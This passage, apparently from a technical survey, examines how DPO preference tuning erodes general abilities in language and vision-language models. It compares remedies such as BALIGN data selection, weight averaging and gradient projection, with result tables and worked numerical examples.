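
| Fifth of the data | Loss on general tests, sorted by margin | Loss on general tests, sorted by length difference | Preference gain, sorted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 3.93 |
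| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 1.67 |

All these models trained on the same number of pairs, so the number of updates cannot explain why the loss ranged from almost nothing to 3.5 points. The result also supports the idea that easy pairs do damage, since a large positive margin means the model already preferred the chosen answer. Similarity affected how much the model learned from the pairs but had no clear effect on how much it lost.

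The next table compares several ways of selecting preference pairs. Each cell gives the change in the average score on five general tests, then the change in preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs where the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness |
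|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −5.35 / +3.76 | −5.42 / +8.67 | −2.31 / +3.33 | −1.49 / +8.06 |
| Random 5% | −2.09 / +3.16 | −1.08 / +7.00 | −1.13 / +1.92 | −0.70 / +3.46 |
| 5% easiest to learn (Selective DPO) | −5.18 / +5.64 | −5.41 / +10.53 | −2.19 / +3.37 | −3.42 / +8.91 |
| 5% with lowest risk (BALIGN) | −0.86 / +4.61 | −0.93 / +10.82 | −0.38 / +3.39 | −0.13 / +8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs is the closest comparison here to stopping earlier. On the helpfulness data, it took about 50 updates, compared with about 1,030 for all pairs. For Llama, this shorter training avoided 61% of the loss on general tests and kept 84% of the helpfulness gain. The trade-off was worse for Qwen, which kept only 58% of the helpfulness gain and 43% of the harmlessness gain.

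Compared with random selection, BALIGN mostly improved preference accuracy, which was 1.5 to 4.9 points higher. It preserved only 0.15 to 1.23 points more on the general tests. Even the 1.23-point difference is weak evidence of better preservation, because nearly all of it comes from HumanEval, where the two models were nine problems apart out of 164.

Short training does not always preserve off-target ability. Selective DPO used the same number of pairs as BALIGN, but it reduced that ability about as much as training on all the data did, or more.

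The study's design favors BALIGN because the method compares pairs with examples from the general test sets, and its settings were tuned on a reserved part of those sets. The tests were therefore not fully independent of the method. Preference accuracy measures how the model ranks stored answers, which may not reflect the quality of the answers it writes.

BALIGN has results only for text models. Its margin and length scores would be easy to compute for pairs about images, since they need at most one pass of the reference model over the data, but its word similarity score would not take the image into account. *SAE-V* (2025) filtered preference data for two multimodal models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B, using features from inside the model. It evaluated the tuned models on LLaVA-Bench, which provides little evidence about off-target losses. More direct multimodal evidence comes from DA-DPO,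 which reweights pairs instead of discarding them, and from the earlier comparisons of broad and narrow preference data.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Developers can also leave the training alone and average its result with the starting model:

θ = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the weights before tuning, θ₁ is the weights after tuning, and a is the tuned model's share in the weighted average of the two. With LoRA, taking this average is the same as multiplying the product of the added matrices by a. Trying another value of a requires only another round of tests.

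The scores need not change in proportion to a. In the invented example below, each number is the correct or preferred answer's lead over its rival, and the model succeeds if the lead is positive. For small changes in the weights, the leads change roughly linearly, so the model with a = 0.5 has leads halfway between those of the other two models.

| Item | Before tuning | After tuning | Averaged weights |
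|---|---|---|---|
| General question 1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| General question 2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| General question 3 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| General question 4 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Preference pair 1 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Preference pair 2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Preference pair 3 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Preference pair 4 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

Tuning lowers the general score from 4 out of 4 to 1 and raises the preference score from 1 to 4. The averaged model scores 3 on the general questions and 4 on the preference pairs. Averaging undoes half of every change from tuning, but most of the leads were large enough to stay positive.

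Averaging weights can also fail. Suppose a useful signal in the network is the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Preference tuning usually moves weights too little for this to happen, but the averaged model should still be tested separately.

Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave the best trade-off of the remedies they compared, on a 3-billion-parameter text model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes two related methods. Online merging, proposed in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), combines each training update with information from the SFT model, so it pulls the model towards the old weights throughout training. PAFT runs SFT and preference tuning separately, then fuses the results. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies merging to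 repeated rounds of DPO. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies it to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which DPO can also worsen. The earlier multimodal experiments did not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Projecting updates away from other tasks

Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would affect another task. If g is the update for the preference data and a is the direction that matters for the other task, training uses

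g′ = g − ( g · a / a · a ) · a

If the preference update is g = (3, 4) and the protected task's direction is a = (1, 0), the projected update is (0, 4). It no longer moves the model along a, but its length falls from 5 to 4, so the preference data have less effect per step. This protects only tasks for which developers have measured a direction, and only approximately, because the directions change as the weights do.

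The selection study also tested OGS, a related method that leaves the updates unchanged but keeps only pairs whose gradients are perpendicular to those of general data. Compared with a random 5%, OGS preserved more general ability in only two of the four settings and produced a smaller preference gain in three. With Qwen on helpfulness, preference accuracy fell by 0.26 points. OGS was designed for SFT data, so a version built for preference pairs might do better.

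Janus-Pro gives another reason to doubt projection. Its gradients for image questions and image generation were already almost perpendicular, so projection would have changed them little. Yet training on both tasks still erased the gain in understanding in the 7B model.

### An order for trying the remedies

Before changing the training, developers should check that the loss is real. When Xu and colleagues added a final alignment stage to Apertus 1.5 70B, its mathematics scores fell, so they left the stage out of the release. They later traced the fall to a mismatch between the tokenizer settings of two training runs. Once they fixed the mismatch, the alignment stage left most abilities about the same. Developers should also check whether answer format explains the loss, for the reasons given earlier.

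The next step is to test checkpoints saved during the run, along with a few averages of the final and starting weights. This requires no new training and gives a baseline for judging other methods. The multimodal studies described here do not compare their remedies with an earlier checkpoint of the plain run, so some of the reported benefits may come from training the model less. A new method is worth the extra work only if it preserves more off-target ability than the best of these checkpoints at the same preference score.

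If none of them is good enough, a lower learning rate is the natural first change, followed by a higher β. Both changes have clear effects in the Apertus sweeps, and the learning rate also mattered in the VaPR experiments. Each off-target test needs its own limit on how far performance can drop.

If a model still loses ability under gentler training settings, the data is probably the cause. For a vision-language model, reweighting easy pairs, as DA-DPO does, has the best direct support, though its benefit varied with the measure of difficulty. Removing pairs with large length differences or extreme margins is also simple enough to try. If the training data has no examples of the lost skill, adding some, preferably with answers in the format that users expect and tests require, is more likely to help than filtering. An SFT term on the chosen answers makes most sense when their probability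 has fallen, which the training logs can show. Online merging and gradient projection are worth trying last because they complicate training and have the least evidence for multimodal models.
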